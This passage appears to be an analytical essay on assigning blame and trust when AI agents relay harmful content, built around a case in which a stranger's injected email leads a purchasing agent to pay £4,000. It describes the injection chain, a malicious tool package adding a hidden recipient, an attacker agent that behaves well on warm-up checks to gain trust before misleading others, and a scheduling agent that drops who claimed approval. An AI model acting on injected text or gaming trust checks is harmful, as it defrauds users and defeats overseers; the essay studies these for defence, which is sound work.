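To divide the blame among these four, the investigator has to ask whether each one caused the harm, how responsible it was for the outcome, and what it should have known. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which draws on psychological theories of blame, treats these questions separately. A party can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without being to blame.

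### Testing for a cause

The usual test of a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. All four pass, because the payment depended on each of them. The test fails when two causes are each enough to cause the harm alone. If the stranger had sent two emails and either would have produced the payment, removing one changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause. CausalArmor fails in the same way when an instruction appears in two documents.

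*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) lets the investigator change some other facts before applying the test. If the second email is removed, the payment depends on the first, so the first is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second is a cause too. Further conditions prevent this method from counting everything as a cause. If the agent paid after reading the first email and never opened the second, the second is not a cause, as long as the investigator's model records which email the agent opened.

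Halpern and Pearl accept that every verdict is relative to a model, and that two closely related models can lead to opposite verdicts. For this reason, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) call such judgements subjective in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. If an investigator's model includes only the agents in the log, the stranger can't be a cause of anything.

Blame is also harder to assign when attackers react to defences. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have survived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. By the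 same reasoning, if an attacker noticed a firm's email filter and used a calendar invitation instead, the firm's decision to filter email would be a cause of the attack. The paper's own definition does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine. In simulations of a card game, correcting for this and a related flaw changed the players' responsibility scores, with the largest total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the scoring method.

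### Four links, four full scores

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no verdict into a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the component became decisive. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive and scores 1. The stranger's two emails would score 1/2 each. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

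For the single email in Helen's case, the scores are:

| Party | What would have prevented the payment | k | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Not sending the email | 0 | 1 |
| Mail tool server | Not returning the email | 0 | 1 |
| Scheduling agent | Reporting that a stranger claimed Helen had approved | 0 | 1 |
| Purchasing agent | Asking Helen | 0 | 1 |

The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a longer chain would just contain more parties with a score of 1. Causation therefore doesn't distinguish the author from the relays.

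*VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for finding the agent behind a failure, has a written rule that the judging model should not blame agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own actions also contributed. The rule is meant to excuse relays, but every relay's action contributed in Helen's chain, so the model could still blame all of them.

The score also doesn't reflect differences in influence. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, give a case where players 1 and 3 could together have changed the outcome, and so could players 2 and 3. All three score 1/2, although player 3 was needed both times. Some versions also let an agent lower its score by planning a backup action. In the version that Triantafyllou and colleagues analyse, an assassin who poisons the water scores 1/2 instead of 1 if he would otherwise have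 poisoned it later. A fraudster could likewise halve his score by scheduling a second email in case the first failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by no longer counting an agent's own backup actions in its favour.

### What each party knew

Chockler and Halpern define a party's blame as its expected responsibility, the average of its responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

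Blame may need to be judged by what a party should have known rather than what it actually believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who treats a patient with a drug, and the patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so they have zero blame given what they believed. But their blame is high given what they should have known, because the medical literature documents the danger and a blood pressure test would have shown that this patient was at risk.

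The scheduling agent skipped a similar check, comparing the sender's address with Helen's, which would have cost about a penny. Suppose, using invented figures, that one email in 1,000 leads to a fraudulent payment, one relayed approval in 50 is false, and nine in ten "approvals" from unknown addresses are false. Each party would have responsibility 1 whenever the fraud succeeded, so its blame equals the chance that the fraud succeeds.

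| Party | What the calculation assumes it knew | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Mail tool server | One email in 1,000 leads to fraud | 0.001 |
| Purchasing agent | One relayed approval in 50 is false | 0.02 |
| Scheduling agent, without the address check | One relayed approval in 50 is false | 0.02 |
| Scheduling agent, with what the check would have shown | Nine in ten approvals from unknown addresses are false | 0.9 |
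| Stranger | One of his fraudulent emails in 50 works | 0.02 |

The skipped check raises the scheduling agent's blame 45-fold, although what it did is the same in both rows.

The cost of a check matters too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what an agent did with each alternative it had:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

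δ is the amount by which the alternative would have reduced the chance of harm. N must be larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost count for less. With N at £1,000, the penny for the address check leaves the scheduling agent's 0.9 practically unchanged. The purchasing agent's alternative was to ask Helen. If that costs £3, its score stays at about 0.02, but if she is on a flight and the delay costs £500, the score falls to 0.01. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. With N at £600, the same £500 delay would reduce the score to 0.003.

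Relays can also excuse themselves by relying on one another. Suppose the scheduling agent has good reason to expect the purchasing agent to catch 99% of false approvals, and the purchasing agent has good reason to expect the same of the scheduling agent. Each then has a blame of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and neither checks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result "disconcerting" in an example involving fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest also judging the group as a single agent, which brings the blame for the two agents together back to 0.02. They leave open how to divide that blame among the members.

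### Intention

The stranger's blame is 0.02, the same as the purchasing agent's and far below the careless scheduling agent's 0.9. His blame is low because most of his emails fail, and he deserves little credit for that. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions out of their definition, so it can't treat an intentional attempt that is unlikely to succeed as worse than an accident.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention fills this gap. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The stranger would not have written if the payment were going to reach him anyway, so he intended it. They note that when success is unlikely, as with a lottery ticket, people would say the agent "hopes" for the outcome rather than intends it, but the definition still applies. A scheduling agent that was only summarising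 its mail would have written the same summary whether or not a payment followed, so it did not intend the payment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure intention and blameworthiness separately because it is unclear how to combine them.

### When the blame belongs to an operator

Applying these ideas to software is contentious. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) finds no agreed formal definition of intention in AI, and reports that a standard textbook calls trying to write one "the road to hell". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in terms of a system's reasons for choosing an action, and researchers can test this definition through behaviour.

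An investigator could run a similar test on the scheduling agent by telling it that the deposit has already gone out and checking whether it still reports an approval. If it doesn't, the agent was probably working towards the payment. That wouldn't make it the source, because an infected agent may have picked up the goal from the stranger's email. Repeating the test with a clean email would show where the goal came from, and neither test requires deciding whether the agent has a mind.

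A mail server has no beliefs or goals, so any blame falls on its operator or developer. In the postmark-mcp case, the intent was that of the developer who added the hidden recipient to the package. An investigator can judge a language model on the information in its log, but blaming the model is still mainly useful for deciding what to repair, because a penalty changes behaviour only if somebody responds to it.

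The operator is usually the one responsible. Helen's firm connected an agent that reads strangers' mail to one that spends money. If she could easily have learned how the pair might fail and added the address check, she is to blame for leaving it out. If the scheduling agent's vendor had promised that the agent verified approvals, the vendor would bear more of the blame.

Human operators can also absorb liability for failures they could not have prevented. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns of these "moral crumple zones". For example, an employee who has to approve payments from one-line summaries never sees the stranger's address. Incomplete logs add to the problem. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that gave it the task, so only the last agent in the chain is visible.

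### Dividing one loss

Dividing the £4,000 requires shares that add up to the total. A common method, the Shapley value, adds the parties one at a time in every possible order, records how much each changes the outcome, and averages the results. Any of the four could have prevented the whole loss alone, so each gets a £1,000 share, including the stranger and the mail server.

The shares of blame differ when the parties differ in ability. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) describe two cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. The first car would have stopped 80% of the time if it had braked, and the second 40%. Either car stopping would have prevented the crash. Their method assigns a responsibility of 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of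 a crash even if both had braked. The same calculation applies to two relays whose checks would catch 80% and 40% of frauds, if either check is enough and they fail independently.

No method has every property one might want. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proved that these four are incompatible:

- The blame adds up to the loss that better decisions would have avoided.
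- Agents that contribute equally to the loss get equal blame.
- An agent that contributes nothing gets none.
- An agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that does at least as well, while the others keep theirs.

The numbers in their proof also fit two relays. Suppose neither relay checks anything, the loss is 2, and either could have prevented all of it with a thorough check. Each gets a blame of 1. The first relay then installs a crude filter that reduces the loss to 1.1 but removes the details the second would need to catch the remaining frauds. The second relay can no longer reduce the loss, so it gets no blame. The first relay's blame rises from 1 to 1.1, even though its filter reduced the loss.

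The Shapley value has the first three properties but not the fourth, so it can penalize partial improvements like this one. Average participation, the method Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, satisfies only weaker versions of the first and fourth. The total blame it assigns never exceeds the loss, but it may leave much of the loss unassigned when several agents would have had to change together.

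Evaluators must also decide how to assign blame when they are uncertain what an agent did. In simulations by Triantafyllou and colleagues, using a best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically blamed an agent too much, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoided this but left more blame unassigned, which they warn can encourage bad behaviour.

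### Filtering too much, or posing as a relay

Rules about blame also affect what relays deliver. Suppose the mail server's operator earns a penny for each email it delivers and has to pay £4,000 for each fraud it lets through. It does best to block any email with more than a 1 in 400,000 chance of being fraudulent. If delivery is worth £2 to Helen, the right threshold for her is 1 in 2,000. The operator blocks the emails between these two thresholds even though she would want them, because it pays for the frauds it misses but not for the useful mail it blocks. The strictest origin-tracking defences blocked useful work in much the same way.

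Excusing relays has the opposite drawback, because a source can then escape blame by posing as one. The developer of a malicious tool server could say that the harmful text came from upstream. Evaluators could excuse a relay only if it can produce the message it received, preferably signed by the sender. The developer of postmark-mcp could not have done so, since no incoming message asked for the extra recipient. But a more careful source could send itself the harmful message from another account, so the record is worth much less if the relay might control the sender. Small relays would also have to pay for storage and keep copies of other people's messages.

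An attacker can also make an innocent relay look guilty. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a corrupt insider who issues a harmful command only when a chosen victim's message is present, and cites that message as the reason. The victim's message is then a genuine cause, with a responsibility of 1. Audita, their auditing system, therefore finds a party culpable only if its own signed conduct breached a duty registered beforehand and the breach made a difference. It also labels faithful relays as conduits. Du and Chen prove that a party which follows the rules is never found culpable, assuming that nobody steals signing keys, all influence passes through recorded messages and the auditor can replay the system. However, a careless relay escapes blame if nobody registered a duty for it to check.

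### Giving the duty to the cheapest preventer

One answer to who should have that duty comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. Suppose Helen's firm receives 1,000 emails and 50 relayed approvals a month, and one of those approvals is a £4,000 fraud. The costs and miss rates here are invented, except that Helen misses one false approval in three, the rate Kelly reported for human approvers.

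| Who checks | Method | Cost of checking | Expected fraud loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | £0 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Mail tool server | Holds 200 emails for review at £2 each; misses 10% of frauds | £400 | £400 | £800 |
| Scheduling agent | Checks each sender's address for a penny; misses 5% | £10 | £200 | £210 |
| Purchasing agent | Asks Helen about each approval for £3; she misses a third | £150 | £1,333 | £1,483 |

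The duty should go to the scheduling agent's operator. Making the purchasing agent ask Helen as well would cost about £147 and save about £133, assuming the two checks miss frauds independently, so giving everyone a duty can waste money. The stranger could have prevented the fraud at no cost, but he isn't in the table because a duty has no effect on someone who ignores it and can't be found.

An obvious objection is that Helen's firm runs the scheduling agent, so the argument leaves the victim to bear her own loss. Supporters can answer that the stranger still owes her the money and that the duty only determines who should take precautions. This is fair if people keep the duty separate from moral blame, but they may not, especially when the stranger has vanished and the operator is the only party left to hold to account.

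The argument also depends on figures that outsiders rarely have. Each operator has a reason to overstate the cost of its own check, and the mail server's review would look cheaper if nobody counted the delay to genuine mail. Which check is cheapest can also change quickly. If fraudsters start writing from hijacked addresses and the scheduling agent's check misses half of them, its total rises to £2,010, and asking Helen becomes cheaper. A fixed duty would then leave the firm relying on a check that attackers had learned to avoid, while the other parties had little reason to add their own.

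## Changing trust after a relay passes on something bad

Helen still has to decide which components to keep. The mail tool server and the scheduling agent both handled the fraudster's email, and a single trust score would be wrong for one of them. Lowering the score of everything that touched the email would penalize the mail server for doing its job, while exempting relays would spare the scheduling agent even though it left out who had claimed the approval.

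### Three scores for one component

It makes more sense to score a component separately on what it says itself, how accurately it relays what others said, and how well it screens out harmful content. The same incident can then raise one score and lower another.

| What the evidence shows | Own statements | Exactness | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| It composed the harmful content | Falls | No change | No change |
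| It passed the content on unchanged and had no duty to check | No change | Rises slightly | No change |
| It passed the content on unchanged but skipped a check that was its job | No change | Rises slightly | Falls |
| It dropped a warning or the name of the speaker | No change | Falls | No change |
| It passed the content on with a correct warning | No change | Rises slightly | Rises |

The mail server belongs in the second row. The scheduling agent dropped the sender's name and skipped the address check, so it should be rated lower for exactness and screening, but its information about Helen's calendar is as reliable as before. She could keep using it for the calendar and stop accepting its reports of approvals. The postmark-mcp package was itself the source of the harm, so even a perfect record of exact relaying would not justify keeping it.

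Older systems for file-sharing networks already kept two scores. De Capitani di Vimercati's 2002 slides on one of them, P2PRep, separate a peer's trustworthiness in providing files from its trustworthiness in voting on other peers. Buchegger and Le Boudec, in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, also keep separate reputation and trust ratings for each participant.

Agents need the third score because exactness and screening can conflict. When GitHub's server began stripping hidden text, its screening improved but its output became less exact, so a combined score might not have changed. The screening score also has to count wrongly blocked useful messages as errors, or a component that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

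### What a recommendation is worth

In an example from Jøsang and Bhuiyan's *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (2008), Alice needs a car mechanic and asks Bob, who recommends David. The paper calls Bob's trust in David functional trust, because David will do the repair, and Alice's trust in Bob referral trust, because Bob only points her to someone else. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) says that in longer chains the last link must be functional trust and every earlier link must be referral trust. A skilled mechanic may be a poor judge of other mechanics, so Alice can't substitute one kind of trust for the other.

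In Jøsang and Bhuiyan's example, referral trust in Bob, who recommends a mechanic, covers both his knowledge of mechanics and his honesty in reporting it. For a relay, these correspond roughly to screening what it receives and passing it on exactly.

They express trust as three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. Each is a fraction whose denominator is the number of experiences so far plus 2. The numerator is the number of good experiences for belief, the number of bad ones for disbelief, and 2 for uncertainty.

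With no experience at all, u is 1. If A trusts B's recommendations and B has an opinion of C, then A's opinion of C is

belief = b(A,B) × b(B,C)

disbelief = b(A,B) × d(B,C)

uncertainty = d(A,B) + u(A,B) + b(A,B) × u(B,C)

Researchers call this discounting, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still gives the same rule. Suppose the scheduling agent has booked a caterer eight times, and seven bookings went well. The purchasing agent has followed 18 of the scheduling agent's recommendations, and 17 turned out well.

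| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent's, of the scheduling agent's recommendations | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Scheduling agent's, of the caterer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Purchasing agent's, of the caterer | 0.595 | 0.085 | 0.32 |

Passing through a relay has mostly turned belief into uncertainty. Jøsang and Bhuiyan write that "uncertainty increases, not disbelief". If the purchasing agent later decided that the scheduling agent was probably hostile, with a belief of 0.1 and a disbelief of 0.8, its opinion of the caterer would become 0.07 belief, 0.01 disbelief and 0.92 uncertainty, so it would know almost nothing about the caterer. This is the right result because a liar's praise is not evidence that the caterer is bad.

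The rule shows how trust in the relay affects trust in what it reports, but it can't show how far trust in the relay should fall when a report turns out to be harmful.

### One harmful message

Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how likely a component is to be malicious after it delivers a harmful message. Suppose 2% of components are malicious, malicious ones emit harm in 30% of their messages, and honest ones relay it in 1% of theirs. If 10,000 components each send one message, the 200 malicious ones send 60 harmful messages and the 9,800 honest ones send 98. A component that has delivered one harmful message therefore has a 60 in 158 chance of being malicious, or 38%, which is enough to put it under suspicion, though it is still more likely to be honest.

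If signed records prove that the component received the harmful text from elsewhere and passed it on unchanged, the 30% no longer applies, because much of it was harm that malicious components wrote themselves. The change in trust then depends on how much more often a malicious component would relay such text than an honest one would.

| What the evaluator knows | How many times likelier from a malicious component | Chance that it is malicious |
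|---|---|---|
| It delivered a harmful message | 30 | 38% |
| The text arrived unchanged, and both kinds relay such text equally often | 1 | 2% |
| The text arrived unchanged, and malicious components relay such text five times as often | 5 | 9% |

The third row is often more realistic than the second, because a malicious relay may let through an attack that an honest one would have dropped, or look for hostile text to pass on. The proof of origin still helps the component a lot, since 9% is far below 38%.

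Repeated incidents should reduce trust more, though. If a malicious component is five times as likely as an honest one to produce each incident, a second incident raises the chance that the component is malicious to 34%, and a third raises it to 72%. This assumes that the incidents are independent, so it doesn't apply to ten copies of one fraudster's email relayed on the same morning. The evaluator also has to allow for how much hostile text each component receives. GitHub's server returns hostile issues to anyone who requests them, as any honest server in its place would. Because these incidents are equally likely whether the server is honest or malicious, no number of them should raise the 2% estimate.

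An undoubtedly honest component can still be a bad filter. If its job includes checking for fraud and it lets through 45 of 50 fraudulent emails, its screening score should be very low whatever the reason. In *MITRA*, Staab and Muller (2010) warn that an evaluator who doesn't know why something failed may treat an excusable failure as evidence of untrustworthiness. Scoring honesty and screening separately limits that mistake, because the firm can replace the filter without accusing anyone.

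Harmless messages also reduce suspicion. With the figures above, ten in a row would bring the component at 38% back down to about 2%. That is fair to an honest relay that was unlucky once, but an attacker can also send ten harmless messages to regain trust.

### Counting one guess five times

Evidence about a component or a claim is also worth less when several reports go back to the same observation. Staab and Muller call this the "correlated evidence" problem. Jøsang and Bhuiyan's method combines independent opinions by, in effect, adding up the experiences behind them. Suppose an anonymous forum post deserves a belief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.7. If five web pages repeat the post and the receiver treats them as five independent sources, belief rises to 0.68, even though the pages add no new evidence.

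The same double counting can happen with a relay. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* points out that the result depends on whether opinions are discounted or combined first. If one relay passes on two people's opinions, and all three parties earn a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, combining the opinions and then discounting them gives a belief of 0.853. Discounting each opinion first gives 0.895, because that order counts the relay twice.

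*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, November 2026) tested whether language models make this mistake. It used 100 scenarios about invented people, places and things, so that the models could not already know the answers. In each, a model read five web pages that made the same claim and showed which page cited which. All the citations led back to one weak origin, such as a guess on a forum or an unsourced wiki edit. In one example, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of a town called Veramoor, and the chain ends at an anonymous poster who admits to guessing. Ninety-six of the scenarios also had a control version, in which at least two independent primary records supported the claim. A model laundered a claim if it presented the weakly sourced version as established fact.

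A second test removed clues in the writing by giving every page the same neutral style. Changing two citations determined whether the pages traced back to one origin or two. The last two columns give the share of claims that each model called established.

| Model | Weak claims laundered (%) | Controls accepted (%) | Neutral pages, one origin (%) | Neutral pages, two origins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
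| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

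Seven models laundered 29% to 96% of the weak claims, and the other five laundered 0% to 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so their low rates weren't just the result of noncommittal answers. Among the six models that laundered most, 79% of the false "established" answers cited agreement among several sources.

Of the five models that did well in the main test, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the citations on the neutral pages. Haiku and Sonnet called most of the single-origin claims established, which suggests that their earlier success depended on the original page sounding unreliable. An attacker would probably fool these two more often with a confident false record than with a hesitant forum post.

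The percentages depend on which model wrote the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini laundered 96% of the main set, which Claude Opus wrote, but 37% of a 30-scenario set written by o3 and 47% of another 30 written by a Gemini model. The ten commercial models stayed in their high or low groups across all three sets, but the two Qwen models did not, so the grouping is more reliable than any single percentage. Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases in which publications had copied a false or unsupported claim from one another. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini rated 12 as established and Opus rated only one that way. Opus already had information about some of the debunkings, which helps explain its result.

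All twelve models are older than today's leading ones. The scenarios were also easier than the open web in one respect, because every page showed its citations. A deployed agent would first have to work out which pages had copied from which others.

### Sending the verdict along with the summary

Models often recognised the weak origin when asked about it directly. GPT-4o correctly labelled the origin of 97 of the 100 weak claims. When Jiao and colleagues then had it summarise the pages and answer the question from that summary alone, it called 76 of the 100 claims established. When they attached its own origin label to the summary, the number fell to three, the same three it had mislabelled.

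This is the same failure as the scheduling agent's, in a form that is easy to measure. The model had the information that should have lowered confidence but left it out when writing a summary for the next step. A label outside the prose prevented the loss, and a fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured record.

A label's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the component that writes it. GPT-4o-mini recognised only 23 of the weak origins, so attaching its own label reduced the number of falsely certain answers only from 96 to 73. With labels from Claude Opus, four OpenAI models that had laundered heavily on their own called none of 400 weak claims established and accepted all 384 controls. Jiao and colleagues also tried a poor labeller, and the same four models then called a weak claim established in 159 of the 164 cases where its label was wrong.

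So the labeller needs its own score, which should be higher than the scores of the agents that use its labels, because one mistake affects all of them. It is also the obvious component to attack, but Jiao and colleagues did not test a hostile labeller. They also did not test reports that contain several claims.

Asking Opus to explain the origin in ordinary prose worked nearly as well. None of the 400 weak claims got through, but the models accepted only 344 of the 384 controls, because Opus sometimes added doubts in its explanations. At Helen's firm, a fixed label reading "claimed by an unknown sender" would have helped more than an instruction to summarise carefully. The purchasing agent could have seen from it how well supported the approval was, though not whether the sender had authority to give one.

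### Punishing the honest messenger

Designers of wireless networks faced the problem of blaming messengers long before there were language-model agents. In some of these networks, devices forward one another's traffic and report neighbours that drop or alter it. Because a device can lie in these reports, a network might punish devices whose reports seem inaccurate. Sen (2010), in *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks*, warns that this may end up "punishing an honest messenger". The network can't check a report against the truth, so it judges the report by how well it fits other devices' existing assessments. The first device to notice misbehaviour will disagree with the others, so it can be punished for an accurate report.

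One system that Sen reviews accepted an accusation only if at least four separate sources made it, and otherwise treated the accuser as misbehaving. That rule discourages devices from reporting first, and a sparse network may not have four witnesses. The rule would also have counted against the agent on Microsoft's platform that called a manufactured accusation a witch hunt. Sen recommends giving unusual reports less influence without punishing whoever makes them. An evaluator can also raise the witness's score if such a report later proves right, since an early correct warning is more useful than later repetitions of it.

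Agent systems can make a cruder version of this mistake by counting how much harmful text passes through each component. Suppose a mail-screening agent forwards 40 suspicious emails to the security team, and 38 are real attacks. A simple count would record 38 harmful messages and make the agent look like the firm's worst component, even though it is the best at reporting attacks. The screening score records 38 correct warnings and two false alarms.

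Rating the content itself can also help. Walsh and Sirer (2006), in *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing*, describe Credence, which lets users of a file-sharing network judge whether a file is authentic. If Helen's firm marks the fraudster's email as hostile, every agent can ignore further copies without lowering any relay's score. The fraudster can get around this by rewriting the email, so the firm still needs scores for components.

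A low score should not always be permanent. The systems in Sen's survey weigh past behaviour differently. CORE gives more weight to old behaviour, which protects a good device from losing its standing over a brief lapse. CONFIDANT gives more weight to recent behaviour, so a good record can't protect a device that starts misbehaving, and old offences count for less over time. A device readmitted this way starts close to the threshold for exclusion, so the network can remove it quickly if it misbehaves again.

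Letting a penalty fade over time suits an infected agent, because its old record is a poor guide to its behavior once its operator has restarted it with a clean memory. It suits a malicious source much less well, because an attacker can wait for the penalty to fade. The developer of postmark-mcp would be no more trustworthy after six quiet months, so a source's score should stay low until there is a better reason to raise it than the passage of time.

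### Throwaway accounts and patient attackers

Treating relays fairly gives malicious sources a reason to pose as relays. A source could send harmful text from a second account to a relay it also controls. The signatures would correctly show that the relay changed nothing, and an evaluator who checked only the signatures would leave the relay at 2%.

The pattern over time is more revealing. An honest relay would rarely keep delivering attacks from accounts that have no history and contact nobody else, so each incident of that kind should count for much more than the five-to-one ratio used above. A stricter rule would blame the relay for any harm it can't trace to someone accountable. That is reasonable for an agent that chooses what to pass on, but it would punish GitHub's server for fetching strangers' bug reports, which its users want it to do.

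A source can also escape its record by opening a new account. Where accounts are free, a source whose account has reached 38% can drop it and start again at 2%. Sen underrates this problem in suggesting that one party running several identities is of little concern, because the network will exclude those that misbehave and keep the others only while they behave well. Sen does recommend identities that are hard to change, and notes that fake ones can get one party's opinion counted more than once.

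In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (March 2026), Abedini, Mavali and colleagues measured what one patient attacker can do to a system of trust scores. Groups of agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent, the attacker, had instructions to defend a wrong answer and rebut the others. An attack counted as successful when another agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on a question that the group got right without an attacker.

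As a defence, the system's owner gave each agent a trust weight and showed it beside the agent's messages. The weight was the square of the agent's accuracy on ten warm-up questions with known answers, so 80% accuracy gave a weight of 0.64. Squaring widened the gap between good and bad agents. The owner scored only the answer each agent gave before hearing from the others, so an honest agent that a neighbour later misled rightly kept its weight.

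The attacker's best reply was to answer the warm-up questions correctly. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No trust weights (%) | Fixed weights, ordinary attacker (%) | Fixed weights, attacker behaves well at first (%) | Same attacker, with random rechecks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
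| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

Fixed trust weights worked well against an ordinary attacker, but they were far worse than no weights against one that waited before attacking. The agents had instructions to follow highly trusted peers, so a false reputation gave the attacker more influence than it would have had without the weights. Updating the weights on a random 20% of the later questions undid much of the damage. Abedini and colleagues conclude that their defence holds against an attacker that waits, but for three of the five models the attack still succeeded more often than with no trust weights.

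The attacker in the last two columns also had an unrealistic advantage, because it knew which questions were the warm-up. But the rechecks rely on questions whose answers the owner already knows, and real work may have few of those. The weights depend only on first answers, so they measure what an agent says itself. An attacker could give the right answer first and then argue for a wrong one, and its weight would not fall.

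Abedini and colleagues tested one attacker at a time, so their results don't show how well the scores would work against many fake accounts. The starting weight probably matters a great deal. In one version of the defence, every agent starts at 0.5, so eight new accounts would have a combined weight of 4, enough to outvote four established agents at 0.9 each, who have 3.6. Starting newcomers at 0.05 would reduce the eight accounts' combined weight to 0.4, but honest newcomers would then take much longer to gain influence.

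### When everything comes through one relay

Position mattered as well as reputation. In groups of six, the attack succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was the hub and the other agents could talk only to it. It succeeded 33% of the time when all the agents could talk to each other, and 24% when the attacker was one of the outer agents around an honest hub.

The mathematical model that Abedini and colleagues fitted to these discussions helps to explain the gap. Let ψ be the weight that an honest agent gives to others' views instead of its own starting view, and N the number of agents. An attacker at the hub that never changes its mind has this share of the group's final average opinion:

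share = 1 ÷ N + ψ × (N − 1) ÷ N

With six agents and ψ at 0.6, an attacker at the hub has a 67% share. In a group where everyone talks to everyone and weights each neighbour equally, the same attacker has 36%, which falls to 28% if the others halve the weight they give it. Halving that weight at the hub leaves the share at 67%, because the formula contains no term for trust in the attacker. The outer agents hear from nobody else, so they can't shift their attention to another neighbour.

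The purchasing agent is in a similar position if it hears about approvals only from the scheduling agent. Lowering the scheduling agent's score will protect Helen's money only if it makes the purchasing agent ask someone else, such as Helen.

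## How the law treats intermediaries

Helen can stop relying on the scheduling agent, but she needs a legal claim to make someone else pay for her loss. Courts had rules for people who carry other people's words long before software did it. Those rules depend on whether the carrier changed the content and what it knew, the same two questions that separate a source from a conduit. They often also depend on whether the carrier chose the recipient. The rules apply to people and companies, so when an agent alters a message, its provider may lose protection.

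### What the EU asks of a carrier

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) exempts three kinds of online service from liability for information that their users supply.

| Service | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit (Article 4) | An internet access provider | It does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or change the information |
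| Caching (Article 5) | A network that keeps temporary copies of web pages close to readers | It does not change the information, respects limits on access, follows industry rules on updating copies, does not interfere with lawful measurement of use, and quickly removes its copy once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered removal |
| Hosting (Article 6) | A site that stores users' posts | It does not know of the illegal content, or removes it quickly after finding out. If someone claims damages, knowing facts that make the illegality apparent also counts |

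A mere conduit stays exempt even if it knows what it is carrying, unless it deliberately works with the sender to break the law. It may make technical changes in transit as long as they leave the information intact. Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services* reproduces the Act's recitals, which deny all three exemptions to a service whose active role gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. The recitals also exclude information the service itself provides.

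GitHub would probably count as the host of the hostile issue in its public repository, so it would be exempt from liability until it knew about the issue. Under Article 7, a service doesn't lose its exemption just because it voluntarily searches for illegal content. Article 8, which EduVerse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces, bars authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store or send. *Recital 11* of the EU's AI Act confirms that the Act leaves these rules unchanged.

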